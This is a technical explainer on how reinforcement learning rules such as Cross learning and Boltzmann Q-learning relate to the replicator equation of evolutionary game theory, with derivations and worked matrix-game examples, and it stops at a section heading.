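# Reinforcement Learning and Replicator Dynamics: How the Two Are Linked and What the Link Shows About Groups of Learning Agents

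## The replicator equation and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and becomes more likely to repeat those that brought high rewards. The replicator equation comes from evolutionary biology and describes how the shares of competing types in a population change as the types that do better than average grow at the expense of the rest. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that a simple reinforcement learner follows this equation as its step size, the amount it changes after each experience, shrinks towards zero.

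The result is most useful when several agents learn at once. Each agent's learning changes the problem that the others face, so the group's behaviour is hard to predict from the learning rules alone. A researcher can use a differential equation to work out whether the group will settle and, if so, where.

### A learner in a repeated matrix game

Most of the theory starts from a matrix game, also called a normal-form game. Two agents each pick one action from a short list without seeing the other's choice, and a table of payoffs determines each agent's reward. The agents play the same game repeatedly, and only what they have learned carries over between rounds.

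An agent's policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses each of its actions. Call the two agents the row agent and the column agent, with policies x and y, so that xᵢ is the probability that the row agent plays action i. The matrix A holds the row agent's rewards: its entry aᵢⱼ is what the row agent receives when it plays i and the column agent plays j. The matrix B holds the column agent's rewards for the same pairs of actions. If the row agent plays i, it can expect the average of row i of its matrix, weighted by the other agent's probabilities:

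(Ay)ᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ yⱼ

Averaging once more, over the row agent's own policy, gives its expected reward per round, written x·Ay.

A learner that is alone in a fixed environment can trust its experience, because each action's average reward stays the same over time. The standard guarantees depend on this. For instance, Q-learning, a widely used method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, provably finds the best policy if it tries every action often enough and its step size declines. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, explain why such guarantees no longer hold once other learners are present. Each agent's rewards depend on what the others do, and the others keep changing their policies, so the environment is non-stationary. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states that treating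 the other agents as part of the environment is correct only while their policies are fixed.

### Four games

Four small games recur throughout the literature. In each cell below, the row agent's reward comes first.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent can cooperate or defect. An agent gets a higher reward by defecting whatever the other agent does, yet both get higher rewards if both cooperate than if both defect.

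| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

In this game, each agent faces a moving target because its better action depends on what its partner has learned so far. If the partner always hunts stag, hunting stag yields 4 and hunting hare yields 3. If the partner always hunts hare, hunting stag yields 1 and hunting hare still yields 3.

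In matching pennies, each agent shows one side of a coin. The row agent wins if the sides match, and the column agent wins if they differ. The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is always the other's loss.

| Matching pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Some authors instead give the winner a payoff of 1 and the loser 0. This halves the speed of learning under the replicator equation but does not change the paths.

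Rock-paper-scissors has three actions, each of which beats one of the others and loses to the third.

| Rock-paper-scissors | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

*Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) also studies versions in which wins and losses differ in size. These versions are no longer zero-sum, and their long-run behaviour can be quite different.

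### The equation for one population and for two

*Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (Taylor and Jonker, 1978) derives the replicator equation in a few lines. Suppose that a population of N members contains several types, and that type i has nᵢ members and grows at a per-capita rate rᵢ. Its share of the population is xᵢ = nᵢ/N. Differentiating shows that this share changes at the rate xᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where r̄ is the population's average growth rate. A type's share can therefore fall even while its numbers grow, if the other types grow faster on average.

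Now let the growth rate of each type be its payoff in a game. If members of one population meet at random and play a game with payoff matrix A, the result is the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [ (Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax ]

The left side is the rate at which the share of type i changes. On the right, (Ax)ᵢ is the expected payoff of type i against a random member of the population, and x·Ax is the population's average payoff. Because of the factor xᵢ, a type with a share of zero stays at zero, however well it would have done, so this kind of selection never introduces new types. Only differences in payoff matter, because the ratio between the shares of two types grows or shrinks at a relative rate equal to the difference between their payoffs.

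Where the two sides of a game have different roles, as in matching pennies, each side needs its own population:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [ (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay ]

dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ [ (Bᵀx)ⱼ − x·By ]

Here (Bᵀx)ⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢbᵢⱼ is the expected payoff of type j in the second population, and x·By is that population's average payoff. Each population's payoffs depend on the make-up of the other, so the two equations are coupled. If the game is symmetric and the two populations start out identical, they stay identical, and the two equations reduce to the one-population equation.

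Garrido-Merchán considers a prisoner's dilemma in which the row agent cooperates with probability 0.5 and the column agent with probability 0.25, and calculates an expected reward of 1.375 for the row agent. Cooperating earns that agent 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, which is 0.625 below its expected reward. Under the replicator equation, its probability of cooperating therefore falls at a rate of 0.5 × 0.625, or about 0.31 per unit of time.

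### What the biological words mean here

That calculation used the same equation for biology and for learning. The table gives the full translation between the two, following Bloembergen and colleagues.

| Evolutionary biology | Game theory | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Player | Agent |
| Type | Action (pure strategy) | Action |
| Share of a type | Probability in a mixed strategy | Probability of an action |
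| Make-up of the population | Mixed strategy | Policy |
| Fitness of a type | Expected payoff | Expected reward of an action |
| Average fitness | Expected payoff of the strategy | Expected reward of the policy |

In work on reinforcement learning, "population" usually means the policy of a single agent. The members of the population are the agent's tendencies to act in one way or another, and no agent breeds, dies or inherits anything. Two learners playing matching pennies therefore make up two populations.

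The replicator equation can describe changes that don't involve reproduction. Taylor and Jonker allowed from the start that shares might change because individuals switch to strategies that are doing well, and they noted that a population state can be read either as a mix of types or as each player's mixed strategy. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) describes how the same equation can arise culturally, when individuals copy better performers with a probability proportional to the expected gain. It can also arise when individuals learn from their own rewards, without copying anyone. According to Garrido-Merchán, the biological interpretation is a metaphor, whereas the equation is an exact mathematical limit of certain learning rules.

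### The equation at work in three of the games

With two actions per agent, one number describes each policy. Let x and y be the probabilities that the row and column agents play the first action in the table. Under the replicator equation, the rate of change of x is x(1 − x) times the difference in payoff between the row agent's two actions. The same form holds for y, using the column agent's payoffs.

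In the prisoner's dilemma this gives

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + y)

The right side is negative whenever x lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the probability of cooperating falls. The same holds for the column agent. Both end at mutual defection, with a reward of 1 each, even if they start close to mutual cooperation, where each receives nearly 3. This happens because the equation increases the probability of actions that give an agent more than its own current average reward, regardless of how they affect the pair's combined reward.

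For the stag hunt the equation is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3y − 2)

An agent moves towards stag only if its partner hunts stag more than two thirds of the time. If both agents start above this threshold, they end up hunting stag, and if both start below it, they end up hunting hare. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on how far each is from the threshold. Agents that start with an even mix, which is natural for learners that know nothing, end up hunting hare and earn 3 when they could have earned 4 by hunting stag.

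Matching pennies behaves differently again:

dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = 2y(1 − y)(1 − 2x)

When the column agent shows heads more than half the time, the row agent shifts towards heads. Once the row agent also shows heads more than half the time, the column agent starts to shift towards tails, and the row agent later follows. Their strategies circle the point where both agents choose heads and tails equally often, but never reach it. This pattern is general in zero-sum games.

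### Terms from game theory and dynamical systems

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. It is strict if any such change would lower that agent's payoff. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt has three: both agents hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag with probability two thirds. In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both agents to choose each action with equal probability.

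A rest point is a set of policies that does not change under the equation. It is stable if paths that start close by stay close, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. A rest point need not be a Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is a rest point because the probability of defecting is zero and cannot grow from there, but it is neither stable nor a Nash equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sigmund state that every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable, and every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. In the two-population equation, only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable, so a policy pair in which either agent randomises cannot attract all the paths that start near it.

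An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is one that a small group of mutants cannot invade. Formally, no mutant may earn more against the strategy than the strategy earns against itself, and if a mutant earns exactly as much, the strategy must earn more against the mutant than the mutant earns against itself. Garrido-Merchán works through the standard example, in which animals contest a resource worth 2 and losing a fight subtracts 4 from an animal's payoff. The stable mixture is half "hawks", which fight, and half "doves", which give way. Hawks and doves each earn 0.5 on average, half of what each animal would earn if all were doves.

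A limit cycle is an isolated closed loop that neighbouring paths wind towards or away from. The loops in matching pennies are not limit cycles, since every starting point has its own loop. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of rest points or cycles as a parameter crosses a critical value. Taylor and Jonker gave an early example, a game with three types in which one payoff, α, can vary. The interior rest point is an ESS only for α below 0, but it does not lose asymptotic stability until α reaches 3. They wrongly concluded that a limit cycle must appear just above 3. A later theorem, which Hofbauer and Sigmund report, rules out limit cycles in the one-population equation with three types and a fixed payoff matrix. Near α = 3 the game is a disguised rock-paper-scissors, and applying Hofbauer and Sigmund's criterion to it shows that just above 3 the paths spiral out to the edge,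 where one type after another nearly dies out.

Chaos is bounded, non-repeating motion in which tiny differences in starting point grow exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent measures the average rate of that growth, and a positive value indicates chaos. With an exponent of 0.1, a small gap between two paths grows tenfold in about 23 units of time, so any error in measuring the starting policies makes long-range forecasts unreliable. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that simulations of the one-population equation show chaotic behaviour with as few as four types.

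These terms also describe training runs. Garrido-Merchán interprets a stable rest point as a run that has converged, and chaos as a run that never repeats or settles. In a cycle, average reward can stay flat while the policies keep changing, so an engineer who watches only the reward curve will mistake the run for a finished one.

### Two separate origins

The study of learning in this field began in psychology. Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published a mathematical theory of learning in 1951 and extended it in a book in 1955. Flood (1952), in *On Stochastic Learning Theory*, summarised the theory, in which an organism chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of responses. Its probabilities for the next choice depend on its present probabilities, the response it has just made and what followed, such as a reward. As one test of the theory, Flood proposed estimating its constants for a man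 and for a rat, then using them to predict what each would win when the two played a non-zero-sum game together. Bush and Mosteller (1953), in *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning*, applied such a model to rats in a T-shaped maze, to the avoidance training of dogs and to people choosing between two options. Cross (1973), in *A Stochastic Learning Model of Economic Behavior*, applied the approach to economics by modelling firms that learn how to act in a market.

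The work on selection grew out of the study of animal conflict. John Maynard Smith and George Price defined the ESS in 1973, but their definition did not describe how a population changes when it is away from equilibrium. Taylor and Jonker supplied that description in 1978 with the equation that Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named the replicator equation in 1983. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that it had appeared earlier in population genetics and in work on chemical networks. Research on selection and research on learning remained separate until Börgers and Sarin applied a version of the Bush-Mosteller theory to games and derived the replicator equation. They presented the result as a "non-biological interpretation" of evolutionary game theory.

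## Cross learning and the theorem of Börgers and Sarin

Researchers call the learning rule in this theorem Cross learning, after Cross's 1973 article on economic behaviour. An agent that uses it stores only its policy. It does not estimate the value of each action or use what the other agent did. After each round, it shifts probability towards the action it just played, and the higher the reward, the larger the shift.

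### The update rule

Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1, and write α for the step size, which also lies between 0 and 1. If the row agent plays action j and receives the reward r, its policy x changes as follows:

xⱼ ← xⱼ + αr(1 − xⱼ)

xᵢ ← xᵢ − αrxᵢ  for every other action i

The first line raises xⱼ by a fraction αr of the gap between xⱼ and 1. The second line reduces the probability of every other action by the same fraction, so the probabilities still add up to 1. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and an agent is equally likely to play either of two actions. A reward of 0.6 then raises the probability of the action it played from 0.5 to 0.53.

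Games with payoffs above 1 or below 0 need scaling first. In the prisoner's dilemma, dividing every payoff by 5 is enough, and the version of matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and 0 needs no scaling. Scaling both agents' payoffs in the same way leaves the paths of the replicator equation unchanged.

Under this rule, a reward of 0 leaves the policy unchanged, and even a low reward makes the action that earned it slightly more likely. Better actions come to be chosen more often only because they earn larger increases in probability. Bloembergen and colleagues point out that the rule is equivalent to "linear reward-inaction", a scheme for learning automata, which are simple devices that adjust their choice probabilities in response to feedback.

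### The expected change in one round

Hold the two policies at their current values x and y. The probability of action i can change in two ways. With probability xᵢ the row agent plays i, receives (Ay)ᵢ on average, and raises xᵢ by an average of α(Ay)ᵢ(1 − xᵢ). With probability xⱼ it plays some other action j, receives (Ay)ⱼ on average, and lowers xᵢ by an average of α(Ay)ⱼxᵢ. Adding these contributions gives the expected change:

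E[Δxᵢ] = xᵢ · α(Ay)ᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ · α(Ay)ⱼxᵢ

Every term contains αxᵢ, which can go outside the brackets:

E[Δxᵢ] = αxᵢ [ (Ay)ᵢ − xᵢ(Ay)ᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ(Ay)ⱼ ]

The last two terms inside the brackets now cover all the actions between them, and together they equal the agent's expected reward x·Ay:

E[Δxᵢ] = αxᵢ [ (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay ]

This is the right-hand side of the replicator equation multiplied by the step size. The same steps give the column agent's equation.

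The average reward appears in the result even though the agent never calculates it. It comes from the second line of the update rule, which lowers the probability of action i whenever another action earns a reward. Because of these losses, i gains probability on average only if its own average reward exceeds the agent's overall average. The derivation also relies on the update being proportional to r. If the update were proportional to r² instead, the average squared reward would replace (Ay)ᵢ, and the agent would favour actions with variable rewards over actions with the same average reward but less variation.

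### A prisoner's dilemma worked by hand

Dividing the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 by 5 gives rewards of 0.6, 0, 1 and 0.2. If both agents cooperate with probability 0.5, each of the four outcomes has probability 0.25, and the update rule gives the following changes.

| Row agent | Column agent | Row agent's reward | Change in its probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.6 | +0.3α |
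| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 0 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 1 | −0.5α |
| Defects | Defects | 0.2 | −0.1α |

The last column averages −0.075α, which matches the formula. Cooperating earns 0.3 on average and defecting earns 0.6, so the expected reward is 0.45 and the expected change is α × 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.45) = −0.075α.

The change in a single round has a standard deviation of about 0.29α, nearly four times the expected change, and a round of mutual cooperation moves the agent in the opposite direction from the expected change. A single round is therefore very weak evidence of the direction in which the agent moves on average.

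### From the average change to the whole path

In their survey, Bloembergen and colleagues derive the differential equation from the expected change by letting the steps become infinitely small. This gives the right equation. Börgers and Sarin proved that an actual learner, despite its random ups and downs, stays close to the equation's solution, which the survey's derivation doesn't show.

Time here is the number of rounds multiplied by α, so a learner reaches time t after t/α rounds. The learners and the replicator equation start from the same policies. For any finite time t and any positive tolerance, the probability that the learners' policies at time t differ from the replicator solution by more than that tolerance shrinks to zero as α does. In the version Garrido-Merchán gives, the random process converges to the replicator solution over any fixed finite stretch of rescaled time.

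Rescaling time is essential, because over a fixed number of rounds a learner's total movement shrinks to zero as its steps get smaller. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the replicator equation takes about 8.7 units of time to lower each agent's probability of cooperating from 0.5 to 0.1, which corresponds to about 8,700 rounds at a step size of 0.001. Short statements of the theorem often leave the rescaling implicit. For example, *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) restates the result as a lemma whose only condition is that α tends to zero.

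The randomness averages out because, when steps are small, many rounds fit into each unit of time. Each change in the policy is its expected value plus a random deviation that averages zero whatever happened in earlier rounds. Over n rounds, the expected changes add up in proportion to n, while the deviations partly cancel and their typical total grows only as the square root of n. The next table shows the effect over one unit of time in the prisoner's dilemma, using the values at probability 0.5 throughout as an approximation.

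| Step size | Rounds | Total expected change | Typical random deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | −0.075 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 100 | −0.075 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | −0.075 | 0.009 |

The random deviation is larger than the trend at the largest step size and about an eighth of the trend at the smallest. Halving the deviation requires a quarter of the step size, and therefore four times as many rounds.

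When steps are small, the policies barely move during a stretch of rounds long enough for the surprises to cancel, so the expected change stays almost constant. Any remaining error carries into later rounds, where the equation may amplify it, but by at most a factor that depends on the length of time and not on α. For a fixed length of time, a small enough step size therefore keeps the error within the tolerance. The argument gives no bound over unlimited time, and the learners' long-run behaviour can differ from that of the equation.

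At any fixed step size, even the average over many runs matches the replicator equation only approximately. The expected change depends on products such as x(1 − x), and once the runs have spread out, the average of such a product differs from the product of the averages.

### Simulations in three games

Bloembergen and colleagues checked the link by simulating pairs of Cross learners in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and matching pennies. They used a step size of 0.001 and several starting policies for each game, then plotted the learners' paths over arrows showing the direction of change predicted by the replicator equation. They report that the paths followed the arrows precisely in all three games.

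This is a comparison by eye, and the small step size makes a close match likely. Matching pennies is the hardest of the three tests because nothing brings a learner that strays back to its original loop. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a learner still ends at mutual defection, because every path leads there. Near the centre in matching pennies, one loop takes about 12.6 units of time, or 12,600 rounds at this step size, during which chance shifts each agent's probability of heads by roughly 0.04. With a step size of 0.1, the same calculation gives a shift of about 0.4, which would make the loop unrecognisable.

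### Probability matching

In a working-paper version of their article, Börgers and Sarin give conditions under which the replicator equation is the limit of the learning model. They found that when these conditions fail, the replicator process remains important, but a second effect appears, which they call "probability matching". This means choosing an option about as often as it yields a reward, whereas an agent maximizing its reward would always choose the better option.

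A small change to Cross's rule is enough to produce the effect. The changed rule gives the agent an aspiration level a, the reward it treats as neither good nor bad. If a reward r exceeds a, the agent shifts towards the action it played by the fraction α(r − a). If r is below a, the agent shifts away from that action by the fraction α(a − r), and the other action gains the probability. Cross learning is the special case in which a is 0 and no reward can be negative.

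Suppose now that the first of two actions pays 1 on 70% of the rounds in which the agent plays it, and otherwise 0. The second pays 1 on 30% of rounds. Let a be 0.5, and let x be the probability of the first action. Success with the first action and failure with the second both raise x by 0.5α(1 − x), while the other two outcomes lower it by 0.5αx. The expected change is

E[Δx] = 0.5α(0.7 − x)

The agent therefore drifts towards playing the first action 70% of the time, which earns it 0.58 per round, while always playing that action would earn 0.7. Under Cross learning, the expected change in x is 0.4αx(1 − x), which is positive for every x between 0 and 1.

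For any two actions with expected rewards R₁ and R₂, the same rule gives

E[Δx] = α [ x(1 − x)(R₁ − R₂) + (1 − 2x)S ]

Here S is the agent's average shortfall, where rewards at or above the aspiration level count as zero. The first term is the replicator equation. The second pushes the agent towards choosing its actions with equal probability. For this family of rules, the second term disappears, leaving only the replicator equation in the limit, if and only if no reward falls below the aspiration level.

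Börgers and Sarin (2000), in *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations*, studied agents whose aspiration level moves towards the rewards they receive. This can help an agent whose initial aspiration level is too high for any action to satisfy, which would otherwise keep moving away from even its best action. But the adjustment also causes probability matching and lasting departures from the highest expected reward. The formula suggests that this happens because, when the best action's rewards vary, some fall below an aspiration level close to their average, so S stays above zero.

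### How special is Cross's rule?

Cross's rule is one of many learning rules related to the replicator equation. In *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules*, Börgers, Morales and Sarin (2004) looked for rules that improve an agent's performance from one round to the next in any environment. They considered two kinds of improvement. A rule is absolutely expedient if it raises the agent's expected reward, and monotone if it raises the probability of the best actions. A large variety of rules have these properties, and all of them are related to the replicator equation. With only two actions, one of the absolutely expedient rules dominates all the others.

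If the other agent's policy stays fixed, one Cross learning update raises the agent's expected reward on average by α times the variance of the expected rewards (Ay)ᵢ, weighted by the agent's own probabilities. In the worked prisoner's dilemma, this gain is 0.0225α. But if the agent with an aspiration level of 0.5 already plays the better action 90% of the time, its next update lowers that probability, and therefore its expected reward, on average.

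These improvements are guaranteed only while the other agent keeps its strategy fixed. When both agents in the prisoner's dilemma use Cross learning with small steps, each agent's expected reward falls from 0.45 towards 0.2.

### A non-biological reading of evolutionary game theory

To investigate analogies between learning and evolution, Börgers and Sarin compared the learning model with a model of biological evolution in the working paper. The biological model also becomes the replicator equation in continuous time. Their non-biological interpretation is based on this match, since individuals who repeat what has worked for them can follow the same path as a population under selection.

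As Cross learners, the individuals in this interpretation don't need to know the payoff table, or even that another agent exists. Classical game theory, by contrast, assumes that players know the whole game and reason correctly about it. Economists can therefore apply the replicator equation to people or firms that adjust slowly and by a suitable rule. In evolution, chance averages out across the many members of a large population at once, whereas a single learner needs many rounds of play for it to average out.

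## Q-learning with exploration as selection plus mutation

Unlike a Cross learner, a Q-learner works out its policy from estimates of what each action is worth. A repeated matrix game has no changing situation to keep track of, so the agent needs just one estimate Qᵢ for each action. After playing action i and receiving the reward r, it makes the update

Qᵢ ← Qᵢ + α(r − Qᵢ)

The estimate moves a fraction α of the way towards the latest reward.

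An agent that always played the action with the highest estimate might never discover that another action had become better. Softmax choice, also called Boltzmann choice, avoids this by giving every action some probability:

xᵢ = e^(Qᵢ/τ) / Σₖ e^(Qₖ/τ)

The temperature τ sets how much the agent explores. If its estimates for two actions are 1 and 0.5, the agent plays the action with the higher estimate 51% of the time at a temperature of 10, 62% at a temperature of 1, and more than 99% at a temperature of 0.1.

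### From estimates to an equation for the policy

The derivation below follows Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*. Suppose for now that the agent updates all its estimates in every round, using each action's average reward against the other agent's current policy. As before, time is the number of rounds multiplied by α. For small steps,

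dQᵢ/dt = (Ay)ᵢ − Qᵢ

Taking logarithms of the softmax formula shows that ln xᵢ equals Qᵢ/τ minus a quantity that is the same for every action. Differentiating this, and using the fact that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

(1/xᵢ) dxᵢ/dt = (1/τ) [ dQᵢ/dt − Σₖ xₖ dQₖ/dt ]

Now put in the equation for the estimates:

(1/xᵢ) dxᵢ/dt = (1/τ) [ (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay ] − (1/τ) [ Qᵢ − Σₖ xₖQₖ ]

The estimates still appear on the right, but only as differences, and the softmax formula turns differences between estimates into ratios of probabilities: Qᵢ − Qₖ = τ ln(xᵢ/xₖ). Averaging over k and substituting gives an equation in the policies alone:

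dxᵢ/dt = (xᵢ/τ) [ (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay ] − xᵢ [ ln xᵢ − Σₖ xₖ ln xₖ ]

The selection term, on the left of the minus sign, is the replicator equation divided by the temperature. The rest is the exploration term, which raises the probability of an action when ln xᵢ is below its average over the policy, so it pushes the policy towards uniform choice. It's also called the entropy term, because −Σₖ xₖ ln xₖ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random the agent's choices are. The column agent has an equation of the same form, with its own payoffs and possibly its own temperature.

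### Memory loss or mutation

Two groups derived this equation independently and explained the exploration term differently. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (Sato and Crutchfield, 2002) models agents with fading memories. Each agent keeps a running total of the rewards from each action, loses a fixed fraction of that total at every step, and chooses by softmax. In the resulting equation, the rate of memory decay multiplies the entropy term, and the agent's sensitivity to past rewards multiplies the replicator term. The ratio of decay to sensitivity therefore acts as the temperature. With perfect memory, the entropy term vanishes, leaving the replicator equation. The paper's examples of chaotic learning in rock-paper-scissors come from the same model.

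Q-learning has the same memory loss. Its update is equivalent to Qᵢ ← (1 − α)Qᵢ + αr, which discards a fraction α of the old estimate. If all actions gave the same reward, the differences between old estimates would fade and the policy would drift towards uniform choice. An agent with perfect memory also chooses by softmax but follows the plain replicator equation, so random choice alone doesn't produce the exploration term.

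Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003), in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems*, interpret the exploration term as mutation. 't Hoen and Tuyls (2004), in *Analyzing Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Evolutionary Dynamics*, defend this interpretation by arguing that mutation increases entropy and that exploration, like mutation, provides variety. Galstyan (2009), in *Continuous Strategy Replicator Dynamics for Multi-Agent Learning*, disagrees, writing that the term has no direct analogue in population biology. In 't Hoen and Tuyls's paper, as in several others, τ is an inverse temperature, so a high value means little exploration.

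In the standard replicator-mutator equation, individuals of type j turn into type i at a constant rate qᵢⱼ, which adds Σⱼ(qᵢⱼxⱼ − qⱼᵢxᵢ) to the replicator equation. If there are n types and all these rates are equal, the added term simplifies to M(1/n − xᵢ), where M is n times the common rate. The next table compares this mutation term (with M = 1) to the exploration term for an agent with two actions.

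| Probability of the rarer action | Exploration term | Mutation term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.097 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.206 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.140 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.49 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.499 |

The exploration and mutation terms are almost equal when the learner chooses all actions with nearly equal probability. They differ more as an action becomes rare, because mutation adds new individuals at a steady rate while the exploration term shrinks towards zero. Mutation can also restore a type that has died out, which the exploration term cannot do. This limitation never affects a softmax learner, because it gives every action a positive probability.

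The difference also affects where learning ends. Suppose one action's reward is always 1 lower than the other's and the temperature is 0.1. The Q-learning equation settles where the worse action has a probability of about 0.00005. If we replace the exploration term with a mutation term that has the same strength near uniform choice, the worse action's probability settles at about 0.05, roughly a thousand times as high.

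The exploration term is closer in form to selection than to mutation. The equation is a replicator equation, run at speed 1/τ, in which the payoff of action i is (Ay)ᵢ − τ ln xᵢ. The added part, −τ ln xᵢ, is a bonus that grows as the action becomes rarer. Galstyan similarly describes exploration as an entropic addition to the agents' payoffs. The name "mutation" therefore fits the term's effect, which is to preserve variety, but is misleading about how the term works. Results that biologists have proved for the replicator-mutator equation don't automatically apply to Q-learners.

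### Where the equation comes to rest

The bonus makes the rest points easy to find. If every action has a positive probability, the policy stops changing only when (Ay)ᵢ − τ ln xᵢ is the same for all actions. This means that

xᵢ = e^((Ay)ᵢ/τ) / Σₖ e^((Ay)ₖ/τ)

Each agent's policy is then a softmax of its actual expected payoffs, given the other agent's policy. When this holds for both agents, their policies form a quantal response equilibrium. Better actions have higher probabilities, but every action keeps some probability. The equation also has rest points where some actions have zero probability. However, Kianercy and Galstyan report that in games with two actions per agent, the corners, where both agents always play a single action, are unstable at any positive temperature.

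In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, cooperating yields 1 + y less than defecting, where y is the other agent's probability of cooperating. At the rest point, both agents cooperate with the same probability x, which solves ln(x/(1 − x)) = −(1 + x)/τ.

| Temperature | Probability of cooperating at the rest point |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.017 |

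As the temperature falls, the rest point approaches mutual defection, the game's only Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, the rest point is the same at every temperature, because the Nash equilibrium is uniform and the exploration term is zero there. Exploration still changes the paths, which spiral inwards to the rest point instead of circling it.

Low temperatures lead close to Nash equilibria in general because they limit how much reward an agent can lose by exploring. Kianercy and Galstyan note that, for fixed rewards, the learning equation minimises a quantity resembling the free energy of physics. This is equivalent to maximising the expected reward plus the temperature τ times the policy's entropy. With n actions, entropy is at most ln n, so an agent at a quantal response equilibrium loses at most τ ln n per round compared with its best action. With two actions and a temperature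 of 0.1, the loss is at most 0.07. The bound shrinks to zero with the temperature, so any limit of these equilibria is a Nash equilibrium. The bound doesn't determine which Nash equilibrium the agents reach in games with several, where the number of rest points can also change with the temperature.

Garrido-Merchán connects this trade-off with entropy regularisation, which adds a reward for randomness to the objective that a policy maximises. According to this analysis, the added term does more than encourage exploration. When its weight is large, it stabilises the training of several agents because the game has only one equilibrium and the dynamics are contractive, meaning that different paths draw closer together.

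### Why ordinary Q-learning leaves the predicted path

The derivation assumed that the agent updates every estimate in every round. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action it has just played. The expected change in Qᵢ therefore contains an extra factor of xᵢ:

E[ΔQᵢ] = αxᵢ [ (Ay)ᵢ − Qᵢ ]

Estimates for rare actions adjust slowly. The possible rest points with all actions in use are the same as before, because the estimates stop changing only when each equals its action's expected reward. But the learning path is different, which may change the outcome in a game with several rest points.

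The initial estimates also matter when an agent's estimates adjust at different speeds. Raising all of them by the same amount leaves the agent's softmax policy unchanged, and has no effect on later policies either if every estimate adjusts at the same speed. But when the speeds differ, two agents that start with the same policy but different estimates follow different paths, so no equation in the policies alone can describe both.

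Frequency-adjusted Q-learning, which Michael Kaisers and Karl Tuyls introduced in 2010, divides the update by the probability of the action:

Qᵢ ← Qᵢ + (α/xᵢ)(r − Qᵢ)

An action with probability xᵢ is updated on a fraction xᵢ of rounds, so the two factors cancel and the expected change becomes α[(Ay)ᵢ − Qᵢ], as the derivation assumed.

The table describes an agent with two actions, one of which it plays 5% of the time. The agent's policy and average rewards stay fixed, and α = 0.01.

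| | Ordinary, 5% action | Ordinary, 95% action | Adjusted, 5% action | Adjusted, 95% action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap closed per play | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0105 |
| Average share closed per round | 0.0005 | 0.0095 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rounds to halve the expected error | 1,386 | 73 | 69 | 69 |

In ordinary Q-learning, the estimate for the common action adjusts 19 times as fast, which can move the policy in the wrong direction. For example, at a temperature of 0.1, estimates of 0.106 for the rare action and 0.4 for the common one produce the 5% and 95% split. Suppose the other agent then changes its behaviour, so that the rare action yields an average reward of 1 and the common action 0.8. The ordinary learner raises its estimate for the common action by an average of 0.0038 per round and for the rare action by only 0.0004, so the better action becomes even rarer for a while.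 With the frequency adjustment, the average increases are 0.004 for the common action and 0.0089 for the rare one, and the better action gains probability from the start, as the equation predicts.

### The cap and the cost in variance

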